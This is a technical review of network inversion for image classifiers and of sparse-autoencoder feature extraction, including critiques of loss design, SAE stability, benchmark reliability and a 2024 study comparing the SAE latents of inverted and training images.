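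The position of the cross in the matrix identifies the class to the generator, although Suhail and colleagues describe the label as concealed. The cross also gives each class its own spatial layout before the classifier has any influence. With ten classes, the cross for the first runs along the top and left edges of the grid, and the cross for the last runs along the bottom and right edges. If the inverted images of these classes differed in the same way, the cross could be the reason. Retraining the generator with the crosses assigned to different classes would show whether it was.

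### What the four losses reward

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α·L_KL + β·L_CE + γ·L_cosine + δ·L_ortho

Let p be the class code, q the classifier's probabilities, and c the intended class. The first two terms are

L_KL = Σᵢ pᵢ·log(pᵢ / qᵢ) and L_CE = −log q_c

The KL divergence is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the code, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the intended class has a probability of 1. With a soft code such as (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), these goals conflict. Writing y for the vector with a 1 at the intended class and zeros elsewhere, the weighted sum of the two terms is lowest at

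q = (α·p + β·y) / (α + β)

With equal weights, the result is (0.83, 0.12, 0.05). The classifier's confidence on these images therefore depends largely on the choice of α and β. With ten classes and numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest entry of a typical code is only about 0.3, so equal weights would set a target probability of roughly two thirds. Inversion accuracy doesn't measure this confidence because it counts only the top label.

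The other two losses push apart the features of the images in a batch. Take two images with the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, and the cosine loss averages this over all pairs, so here it is simply 0.6. The orthogonality loss uses the Gram matrix, which holds the dot product of every vector with every other and with itself, and compares it with the identity matrix:

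G = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]

L_ortho = (0² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0²) / 4 = 0.18

Both losses penalise these features for being too similar, but the losses are lowest at different angles. If the second vector turned to (−1, 0), the cosine loss would fall to −1, while the orthogonality loss would rise to 0.5, because it is lowest at a right angle. The orthogonality loss also depends on the vectors' lengths, unless the features are scaled to unit length first. Doubling the second vector raises the orthogonality loss to 2.97 but leaves the cosine loss at 0.6.

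The diversity losses can reward differences in penultimate features that the classifier's final layer ignores. Suppose that the class's row of the final weight matrix is (1, 1). The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give a logit of 1 because they differ along (1, −1), which has no effect on that logit. More generally, when two images must have the same logits and different penultimate features, the difference between their features has to lie in the null space of the final layer. Codes that specify different probabilities do allow some variation that affects the classifier's output.

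Suhail and colleagues found that weighting the cosine loss more heavily made the images more varied, within and between classes. Any later analysis of these features, including their own with a sparse autoencoder, therefore partly measures variation that the losses introduced.

### Three settings of one method

With soft codes, the method gives varied images that resemble nothing in the training data. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (March 2025), Suhail and Sethi switched to one-hot codes such as (1, 0, 0). With such a code, the KL divergence reduces to the cross-entropy, −log q_c, so the loss no longer limits the classifier's confidence. They made images for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The classifiers labelled these images with near-perfect confidence, though the images still looked quite unlike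 the training data.

Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, wanted the opposite: images close enough to the training data to expose a privacy risk. They kept the one-hot codes and added terms for four properties:

- Stability: the classifier should give the same confident answer after a small change to the image.
- Small gradients: the loss on the image should have a small gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, since training has already reduced the loss on real training images.
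- Smoothness: neighbouring pixels should have similar values.
- Valid brightness: pixels should stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 1.3 adds 0.3 to the loss.

The images now resembled the training data, though less closely as the training set grew. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 images for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and from 1,000 to 10,000 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The SVHN set was a cleaned version with one digit per image. Some of the CIFAR-10 reconstructions were imperfect.

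All the loss terms were used together, so it is hard to say which one produced the resemblance. High confidence can't be responsible, because the classifiers were very certain about the counterfeits. Small gradients don't distinguish training images well either. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor q − y, which is close to zero for any image that the classifier labels with near certainty, including a counterfeit. That leaves stability, smoothness and valid brightness, and the last two are ordinary image priors that would make almost any picture look cleaner. The decline in resemblance with larger training sets is more informative. If the loss weights stayed the same, the priors did too, so the decline must come from the classifiers.

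Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *TLDR*, extend the method to a range of architectures and report high similarity to the training images, measured by SSIM. This score compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, had already given scores for the same approach, comparing each reconstruction with its closest match in the training data:

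| Classifier | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

They conclude that fully connected networks memorise the most and convolutional networks the least, although on SVHN the convolutional network scored slightly above the transformer. The ranking is plausible, since a fully connected layer has separate weights for every pixel. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because any decent drawing of a 7 will resemble some 7 in a large collection. A score of 0.83 is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the average score of unseen test images against their own closest matches.

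A reconstruction can also look like its class without copying any image in it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that recover training data, notes that some researchers believe model inversion can recover only a representative sample of each class. Such a sample may be as damaging as a copy for a face recogniser with one person per class, but for a class like "truck" it would reveal little about any particular photograph.

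The contrast between the three settings matters most for the question of features. All three use the same simple convolutional classifier design and the same four datasets. Depending on the codes and the extra terms, the generator produces varied but unrecognisable images, near-certain counterfeits, or something close to a training image. None of these results is the single definitive picture of what the classifier has learned.

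### Telling the two contributions apart

Bayes' theorem gives a clean way to state the problem:

p(x | φ) ∝ p(φ | x)·p(x)

A trained classifier gives each image one fixed activation, so for a chosen φ it determines only which images qualify. Any preference among those images comes from the prior, p(x). In a decoder, p(x) reflects the training photographs. A conditioned generator has no explicit p(x), but its architecture, codes and losses serve as the prior.

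To test whether a feature of an inverted image comes from the classifier or the prior, we can change the prior and keep the classifier fixed. Suppose an inverted cow appears on grass. We could train one decoder on photographs of cows in fields and another on photographs of cows in barns and on beaches, then give both the same activation. If both decoders produced grass, that would suggest it came from the activation. If only the first did, the grass more likely came from its training photographs. The equivalent test for a conditioned generator is to vary the random seed, the loss weights and the positions of the crosses.

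*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* compares its own reconstructions with those of a trained decoder. On the same ImageNet classifiers, its reconstructions had an SSIM 1.9 to 3.6 times that of the decoder's. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its reconstructions scored 0.703 and the decoder's scored 0.197 at the original 32 × 32 size, but the decoder's scored higher when the researchers enlarged the images to 224 × 224 and evaluated them at that size. Someone who saw only the decoder's 32 × 32 images could easily conclude that the classifier had discarded detail it had kept.

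Agreement between priors isn't conclusive, because the priors may share a bias. For example, ten decoders trained on ImageNet will all tend to put boats on water. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a classifier may respond to several cues for a class, and each prior may make a different one more likely to appear.

The reverse test keeps the generator's design fixed and changes the classifier, as Teterwak and colleagues did with robust and standard networks. Each classifier gets its own newly trained generator, so the generator must be trained several times per classifier to show how much the pictures vary by chance. A classifier with random weights is a useful control, because textures that appear in both its inversions and a trained classifier's can't be features that the trained one has learned.

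One result from Teterwak and colleagues shows why both tests are needed. They rotated photographs by 90 degrees, reconstructed them from the robust classifier's logits, and rotated the results back. Background textures came out fairly well, but the animals were badly distorted. Both the classifier and the generator had trained on ImageNet, where animals are nearly always upright, so the classifier may encode sideways animals poorly or the generator may be unable to draw them. Retraining only the generator on rotated photographs would separate these explanations. If the animals then came out intact, the logits must have contained their shapes.

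## How does a sparse autoencoder extract features from a classifier?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a classifier's activations as input, rather than images, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Most evidence about SAEs in vision comes from natural images rather than inverted ones.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form:

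z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each entry of z is an SAE latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. An SAE usually has several times as many latents as the layer has units. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents because ReLU keeps them from being negative. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as units could use one latent for the positive part of each unit and another for the negative part. It would then reproduce every activation perfectly, but its latents would give us no new information.

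Consider again a layer with two units, and suppose an image produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE could write it as one unit of (1, 0) plus one unit of (0, 1), at an L1 cost of 2. If it has a latent for the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), it could use that latent alone with a value of 1.41, at a cost of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss favours the diagonal. One encoder that produces this code is

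z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

z₃ = ReLU(1.41·h₁ + 1.41·h₂ − 1.41)

For (1, 1) the code is (0, 0, 1.41), and for (1, 0) it is (1, 0, 0).

In the first section, the two axes stood for stripes and wheels, and the diagonal for feathers. This SAE would wrongly detect feathers in an image that shows both stripes and wheels, and the loss does not penalise this mistake. If stripes and wheels often appear together, the SAE can lower its loss by learning a diagonal latent for the pair, even when the network has no third feature.

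The penalty makes latents too small. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the diagonal latent is 1.31 instead of 1.41, and the reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93). The penalty also depends on the lengths of the directions, because doubling a direction's length and halving its latent gives the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Some researchers therefore fix every direction's length at 1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) instead multiplies each latent by its direction's length in the penalty.

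The top-k rule keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the SAE can train on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. If the encoder takes the dot product of (1, 1) with each of the three directions, it gets 1, 1 and 1.41. With k = 1 it keeps only the 1.41, and the reconstruction is exact. The drawback is that every activation gets the same number of latents, whether it comes from plain sky or a crowded street. Olson and colleagues also tested a gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. They found little difference between the three designs when they used the codes for classification.

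### Which activations to train on

An SAE describes one layer, so the choice of layer largely determines what kind of feature it can find. Gorton studied the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014, and found features for edges, curves and brightness gradients. Features in later layers represent object parts and whole categories. Latents in later layers are also easier to relate to the logits because fewer steps separate the two.

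A convolutional layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image, and an SAE can be trained on these vectors individually or on their average. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the individual vectors from the last grid of a ConvNeXt classifier, which has 7 × 7 positions with 768 channels each. Each image therefore supplies 49 training vectors, and a latent that responds to landing gear can also show roughly where it is. The classifier then averages the 49 vectors. An SAE trained on the average would be closer to what determines the label, but it would lose the locations, and a small part that strongly affects only one position would have a forty-ninth of that effect on the average.

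Training on every position of every image takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a sample. Gorton took ten positions per image and chose strong activations more often than weak ones, because activations are weak at most positions in InceptionV1, for example on backgrounds. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) used the ten strongest. Favouring strong activations could hide what we most want to find. If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass behind them, an SAE rarely trained on background positions is less likely to learn a grass latent.

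The size of the dictionary, the set of directions, also varies. Gorton used two to eight times as many latents as units, Bozoukov used 16 times as many, and the aircraft SAE has 8,192 latents for 768 channels. If an SAE has too few latents, unrelated features have to share them, while an SAE with too many can give common combinations of features their own latents, as in the example with stripes and wheels. In the extreme case, an SAE with one latent per training activation could represent each activation with a single latent, and its latents would only be a list of the data.

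Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead latents, which never activate. Bozoukov reduced their number by making the decoder matrix the transpose of the encoder matrix, so each latent detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction.

### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name one, a researcher usually runs many images through the classifier and the encoder, collects those that activate the corresponding latent most, and looks for what they share. For the aircraft SAE, this meant ranking test-set patches by each latent's value and inspecting the top 50.

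The images that activate a latent most strongly can be misleading, because the latent may respond to one thing at full strength and to others at half strength. Gorton therefore divided the range from zero to the latent's maximum activation into ten intervals and sampled images at random from each. Gorton also used activation maximization, which helps isolate what causes the response, whereas natural images show how the latent behaves in normal use. Bozoukov found that activation maximization produced very abstract pictures for InceptionV1's middle layers, and relied on natural images to interpret them.

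A latent's name also implies that images where the latent is inactive lack the named feature. One aircraft latent mostly responds to rear landing gear, and all of its top 50 patches show Boeing 737s. If it barely responds to the rear landing gear of other airliners, "landing gear" is the wrong name and "the underside of a 737" may be better. The top 50 patches can't show which name is right, because none of them show other airliners.

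Language models can write the names automatically, which makes it possible to test the names. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) takes the 20 images with the highest activation for a latent and bases a description on the five least similar to one another. The test then ranks this description against four from other latents. A useless description would rank third out of five on average. This fairly tests whether a description is more specific than the alternatives, but a latent can pass without influencing the classifier's answer.

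### What SAEs have found in image networks

Earlier researchers had found units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular orientations, but some orientations in between had no unit. Gorton trained an SAE on the layer with most of these units and tested its latents on synthetic curves of known orientation and radius. Some latents matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations.

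The synthetic curves are more convincing evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs because they show how the response changes as one property varies. But they don't show that the network treats each new orientation as a separate feature. If two units respond broadly to neighbouring orientations, a weighted sum of them can peak halfway between, even if no later layer uses that sum. Determining whether the network uses it would require checking the later layers.

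Gorton also found that the SAE split units with mixed responses into several latents. One unit in an early layer, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and other patterns. A "double curve" unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two latents for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. In these, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, and those of the single-curve latents rose.

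This result differs from the toy example, where the penalty favoured the combined direction, probably because the data differ. A direction lowers the penalty when activations often lie along it, and an image position rarely contains both curves at once. The result supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the set of latents depends on λ. Gorton presents all these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

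InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches, which apply filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained SAEs on a single branch in each of two layers, assuming that each feature would lie within one branch. Later SAEs trained on a whole layer contradicted this. No latent lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The original latents remain valid, but single-branch SAEs miss features that the branches share.

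Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers in the middle of the network and looked for specialised branches. In several layers, the 5 × 5 branch contributed heavily to latents for animals. The latents in earlier layers were for animals in a particular pose or position, and those in later layers were for particular dog breeds. One branch with 1 × 1 filters contributed heavily to colour latents. Bozoukov also traced a connection across three layers by removing the activation associated with one latent and finding what changed most in the next layer. The connection ran from latents for animals facing left and right to one for animal faces, and then to latents for white fur and dogs' legs.

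About 40% of one latent's total length lay in the 5 × 5 branch, which Bozoukov takes as a sign of specialisation. Whether 40% is high depends on the size of the branch. If the branch held one in eight of the layer's units, a direction spread evenly over the layer would have √(1/8), or about 35%, of its length there. A comparison with random directions would make the case for specialisation much stronger.

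#### Aircraft parts in a ConvNeXt classifier

The aircraft study also tests whether its latents affect the classifier's output. The classifier sorts aircraft into 70 families and is correct on 92.2% of test images. From its 8,192 latents, the study selects eight with recognisable themes, including fuselage windows, biplane struts and landing gear. None of the eight responds to a single part in all of its top examples.

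For each latent, the researcher took the 50 patches that activated it most and intervened in two ways. The first was to blur part of the image, either around the patch or elsewhere. The second was to set the latent to zero at all 49 positions, decode the altered codes and run the rest of the classifier on the result. The table gives averages over the eight latents. Effects of the second intervention are measured against a reconstruction that left the latent unchanged.

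| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring 3 × 3 positions around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurring 3 × 3 positions elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Setting the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Setting a random latent to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring had a far larger effect than removing the latent. The study concludes that the latents mark important regions but that no single one determines the classification, because the evidence is spread over many latents and positions. That seems right, although both controls are fairly weak. A random region is more likely to contain sky or runway, so part of the difference may only show that aircraft matter more than their surroundings. Few of the 8,192 latents should be active on any image, so a random one is probably already at or near zero, and setting it to zero changes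 little or nothing. Removing a different latent of similar strength would be a better comparison.

#### Features under a change of domain

Olson and colleagues asked whether SAE codes stay useful when the images change. They trained SAEs on the final output of three networks: DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet classifier. Then they trained a linear classifier on ImageNet photographs, with either the original output or the SAE code as its input, and tested it on several other image collections that use ImageNet's labels. The table shows accuracy with the original output, followed by accuracy with the code.

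| Network | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

SAE features had mixed effects on generalisation to new domains, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they improve it. The SAE code improved DINOv2's results on three of the four new collections and CLIP's on two, but the largest change in the table is DINOv2's loss of nearly nine points on artistic renditions. The ResNet did worse with the code on every collection. It is also the only one of the three models trained as an ImageNet classifier, so it is the closest to the networks that people usually invert.

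Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's output is too specific to ImageNet. This would also be a problem when analysing inverted images, which can differ from photographs at least as much as sketches do. An SAE trained on photographs may have no suitable directions for inverted images.

Their other test is more favourable to SAEs. ImageNet's classes are grouped in a hierarchy, where killer whales and grey whales, for example, are both whales. They counted the latents that were active for over 99% of the classes in a group. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents qualified, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units. The SAEs clearly found structure that random directions miss, but only about one latent in a thousand met the standard.

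### PCA, t-SNE and matrix factorisation

Older methods can decompose the same activations, and they differ mainly in their assumptions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. It is quick and shows how many dimensions the activations really use, but it can't find more directions than there are units, so it can't separate features in superposition. Its codes are also dense, so most components contribute to every activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the data using directions and weights that are never negative, so parts add up and never cancel. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF's codes between those of PCA and k-means, which assigns each activation to a single cluster. It notes that NMF gives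 particularly interpretable directions but reconstructs less accurately than PCA. NMF also requires non-negative activations, which ReLU layers provide. For other layers, *SCoCCA* (2026) makes the activations non-negative by adding a constant to every value, but the result may then depend partly on that constant. t-SNE places each activation on a two-dimensional map so that close neighbours stay close, which can show whether inverted and natural images form separate groups. But the map's axes have no meaning, the distances between groups are unreliable, and t-SNE gives no directions that one could add to an activation or remove from it.

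The data affect how well these assumptions work. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) compares several methods on image pixels. On faces, PCA gave features spread over the whole image and NMF gave more localised ones. On small patches of natural scenes, sparse dictionary learning, the forerunner of the SAE, gave localised features, but PCA and NMF did not. An SAE does not require its directions to be at right angles and can have more directions than units, but it assumes that few features are active at once.

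### Accurate reconstructions and wrong features

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over the data. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and the aircraft SAE scores 0.9978. An SAE can raise this score by using more latents at once, so the score means little without the number of active latents.

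A small reconstruction error can matter if it lies in a direction that affects the logits. At the penultimate layer, replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ changes the logit for class c by w_c·(ĥ − h), where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for that class. This change is zero if the error lies in the final layer's null space, but it can be large if the error lies along w_c. Explained variance weights errors in all directions equally, so running the classifier on the reconstructed activations and comparing the logits is a useful additional check.

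A bigger problem is that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations made from known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. The researchers trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity.

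All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. A true feature counted as recovered if a latent pointed in nearly the same direction. Three of the SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, which used the top-k rule, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

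The features in this experiment occurred independently, which is unrealistic, and real image classifiers may be easier or harder to decompose. The bias towards common features is still a concern for explaining classifiers, because a watermark on a few hundred training photographs might determine the label whenever it appears yet be too rare to get its own latent.

### Different seeds, different features

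Training the same SAE twice on the same activations, with different random starting weights, can give different latents. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured this in several vision networks. It matched the latents' directions across two runs as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. The results suggest that, as a first approximation, only about half of the features remain when the SAE is retrained from different starting weights.

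Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, and the SAE has eight latents to cover it. Eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart work equally well whether they start at 0 degrees or at 20, but the two sets have no direction in common. This could apply to Gorton's curve detectors. If so, the network's ability to represent intermediate curves would be real, but the choice of orientations would come partly from the SAE.

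*Archetypal SAE* proposes to fix the problem by keeping every direction within the range of the data, and reports much better stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that both runs in the comparison started from the same directions, obtained by k-means clustering. The comparison therefore did not test whether different starting points lead to the same result. This objection seems decisive against the evidence for stability, but it leaves open whether the constraint helps.

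Training an SAE on more tokens doesn't stop its latents from changing between random seeds, at least in language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens and found instability throughout that range. Latents that did not reappear with another seed could still receive plausible descriptions, so a convincing description doesn't show that a latent is reproducible. A large share of latents were stable on the trained GPT-2, but hardly any were on a GPT-2 with random weights. Reappearance across seeds is therefore some evidence that a latent reflects something the network has learned, and checking for it takes little compute on a small image classifier.

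An SAE learns directions that lower its error on the activations it receives, so training it on photographs can give a different dictionary than training it on inverted images, even for the same classifier.

### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

If an SAE's latents come from training, an SAE with random parts should do much worse than a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained only the decoder. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for one SAE type at one layer. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as a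 profession, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

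In a separate test, a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were correct 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline for each measure. Across three layers of two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The third baseline is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature and turns this far towards it reaches a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, so it could respond to the feature quite well. Korznikov and colleagues are convincing on the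 narrower point that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found the network's features, because largely random SAEs score nearly as well.

They also ran a small check on four layers of CLIP's vision network, comparing images that activated latents in trained SAEs with images that activated latents in SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They judged the images by eye and report no scores. Together with the gap Olson and colleagues found between SAE latents and random directions, this suggests that training makes a difference in vision, perhaps to a small share of the latents.

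*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs in language models, using both Gemma-2-2B and synthetic activations with known features. Two of SAEBench's six tests failed badly. One measures whether removing latents can correct a deliberate bias in a probe, such as treating "male" as evidence for "doctor". On synthetic data, this test scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures whether removing latents damages one concept without damaging related ones. With 500 latents removed, its scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

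The better tests had limits too. On synthetic data, probing accuracy generally rose with SAE quality. But a probe using 16 latents scored above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the average match between the SAEs' directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

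None of the audit's results come from image classifiers, so the exact scores may not carry over. The failure of the bias-removal test is still relevant, because some researchers use SAE latents to decide which weights to edit to remove a classifier's bias. Because an image classifier produces a short list of logits, we can measure a latent's effect on every class directly instead of inferring it from a benchmark.

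## What has been found by extracting features from inverted images?

Suhail, Tang and Sethi seem to have published the only direct attempt, in November 2024. Their most interesting finding was that inverted images and training images of the same class activated different latents. If this holds up, a classifier may have ways of reaching a label that real images don't trigger. However, the generator's training could have produced a similar result, and the paper reports too little to tell these explanations apart.

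### The 2024 experiment

Suhail, Tang and Sethi trained classifiers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, then trained conditioned generators to invert them, with an inversion accuracy over 95%. They recorded the inverted images' activations at the penultimate layer and analysed them with PCA, t-SNE and an SAE.

The activations of the inverted images were widely spread on the plane of the first two principal components, where the researchers also drew the classifier's decision regions. Each class formed two clusters on the t-SNE maps. Within a class, images from different generators activated different SAE latents, and training images activated a different set from inverted ones. Suhail, Tang and Sethi suggest that the difference between training and inverted images could help to detect anomalies.

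The paper doesn't report the SAE's size, its sparsity, or how well it reconstructed the activations. It gives no figures for the overlap between the sets of latents, so "different" could mean that one latent in fifty differs or that nearly all do. It also reports no interventions, such as removing a latent and checking whether the label changes. Suhail and Sethi list the SAE analysis as future work in a shorter paper on the method, and the November paper leaves quantifying the results to future work. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* and the group's later papers on detecting unfamiliar images include no further SAE analysis. There seems to be no independent replication.

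### Variety that the losses reward

Because the generator's diversity losses reward differences between the images' late-layer features, some of the variety that the SAE found probably comes from the generator's training. The 2024 paper doesn't say how heavily it weighted these losses, but Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, train a similar generator with a weight of 1 on the cross-entropy and 10 on the cosine loss, rising to as much as 100. (As printed, their cosine term would reward similar features. This is presumably a slip, since they describe its purpose as diversity.)

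These differences can lie entirely in directions that the final layer ignores. In a layer with hundreds of units, each generator would probably use a different set of these directions, depending on its random starting weights. An SAE could then correctly show that two generators activate different latents, even though the differing latents don't affect the classifier's answer.

At least 502 dimensions of a 512-unit penultimate layer have no effect on ten logits, so many latents could be irrelevant to the label. If the inverted images' activations varied equally in every direction, only about 2% of their variance would lie in the dimensions that affect the logits. Multiplying each latent's direction by the final weight matrix W would show how much that latent can change each logit, and therefore whether the latents that differ between generators are relevant to the label. This check needs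 no further training.

The cosine loss might also explain the two t-SNE clusters. For example, if four images have features of length 1, two pointing along (1, 0) and two along (−1, 0), the average cosine over the six pairs is −1/3. It is also −1/3 if the features point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Two tight clusters can therefore give the same cosine loss as an even spread. The orthogonality loss favours the even spread, so the outcome depends on how the two losses are weighted. The features of real inverted images can't be fully opposed, because they all have to raise the same logit, but the parts that don't affect that logit can be. The classifier might also recognise two versions of each class, though it would be quite a coincidence for every class to have exactly two.

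The decision regions are also hard to interpret, because a point on the PCA plane specifies only two coordinates of the activation and the label depends on the others too. To label the point, one can either fix the remaining coordinates, for example at their averages, or fit a new classifier to the plane. These choices can give different maps. In the original space, the final layer is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat and is described exactly by the layer's weights W and biases b.

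A different inversion method could produce the opposite SAE result. Suppose we make an image by matching a photograph's activation at the penultimate layer. An SAE on that layer takes only the activation as input, so if the match is exact, its latents are identical for both images, even if the new image looks like static. This agreement would result from the inversion method and wouldn't be evidence about the classifier. The latents of an SAE at another layer could still differ.

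### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active for both images divided by the number active for at least one. If a training image of a 7 activates latents {3, 7, 12, 20} and an inverted 7 activates {3, 7, 31, 44}, they share two of six latents, so the Jaccard index is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Whether 0.33 is low depends on the baseline. Two training images of a 7 might overlap no more than this, in which case the inverted image's overlap would be normal. The overlap between random sets of latents also varies with the SAE's settings. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses 7,680 latents with 128 active per image, so two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.008. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,048 latents with up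 to 384 active, so the overlap would be up to about 0.10.

The Jaccard index also doesn't measure how strongly each latent activates. Suppose a training image and an inverted image each activate four latents and share two of them, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. In the training image, the shared latents have values of 5 and 4, and the other two have values of 1. If the same is true in the inverted image, the cosine similarity of the two codes is 0.95. If the inverted image's shared latents instead have values of 1, and its other two have values of 4 and 5, the cosine similarity is 0.21.

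Neither measure detects what the SAE leaves out. Suppose an SAE has directions for the first two units of a layer but none for the third. A training image with the activation (3, 0, 0) and an inverted image with (3, 0, 4) then get the same code, so their overlap is 1. But the SAE reconstructs the inverted image's activation as (3, 0, 0), which misses 64% (16/25) of the activation's squared length. Any comparison of latents should therefore report the reconstruction error for inverted and natural images separately. Olson and colleagues have done something similar for photographs by testing how well their SAEs reconstruct the activations of image collections that differ from ImageNet to varying degrees.

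### What to train the SAE on

An SAE trained on natural images represents inverted images using the features of natural images. This makes it suitable for testing whether an inverted "cow" contains the features that the classifier detects in photographs of cows. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly compares real photographs with generated versions of them, encoding both with the same trained SAE.

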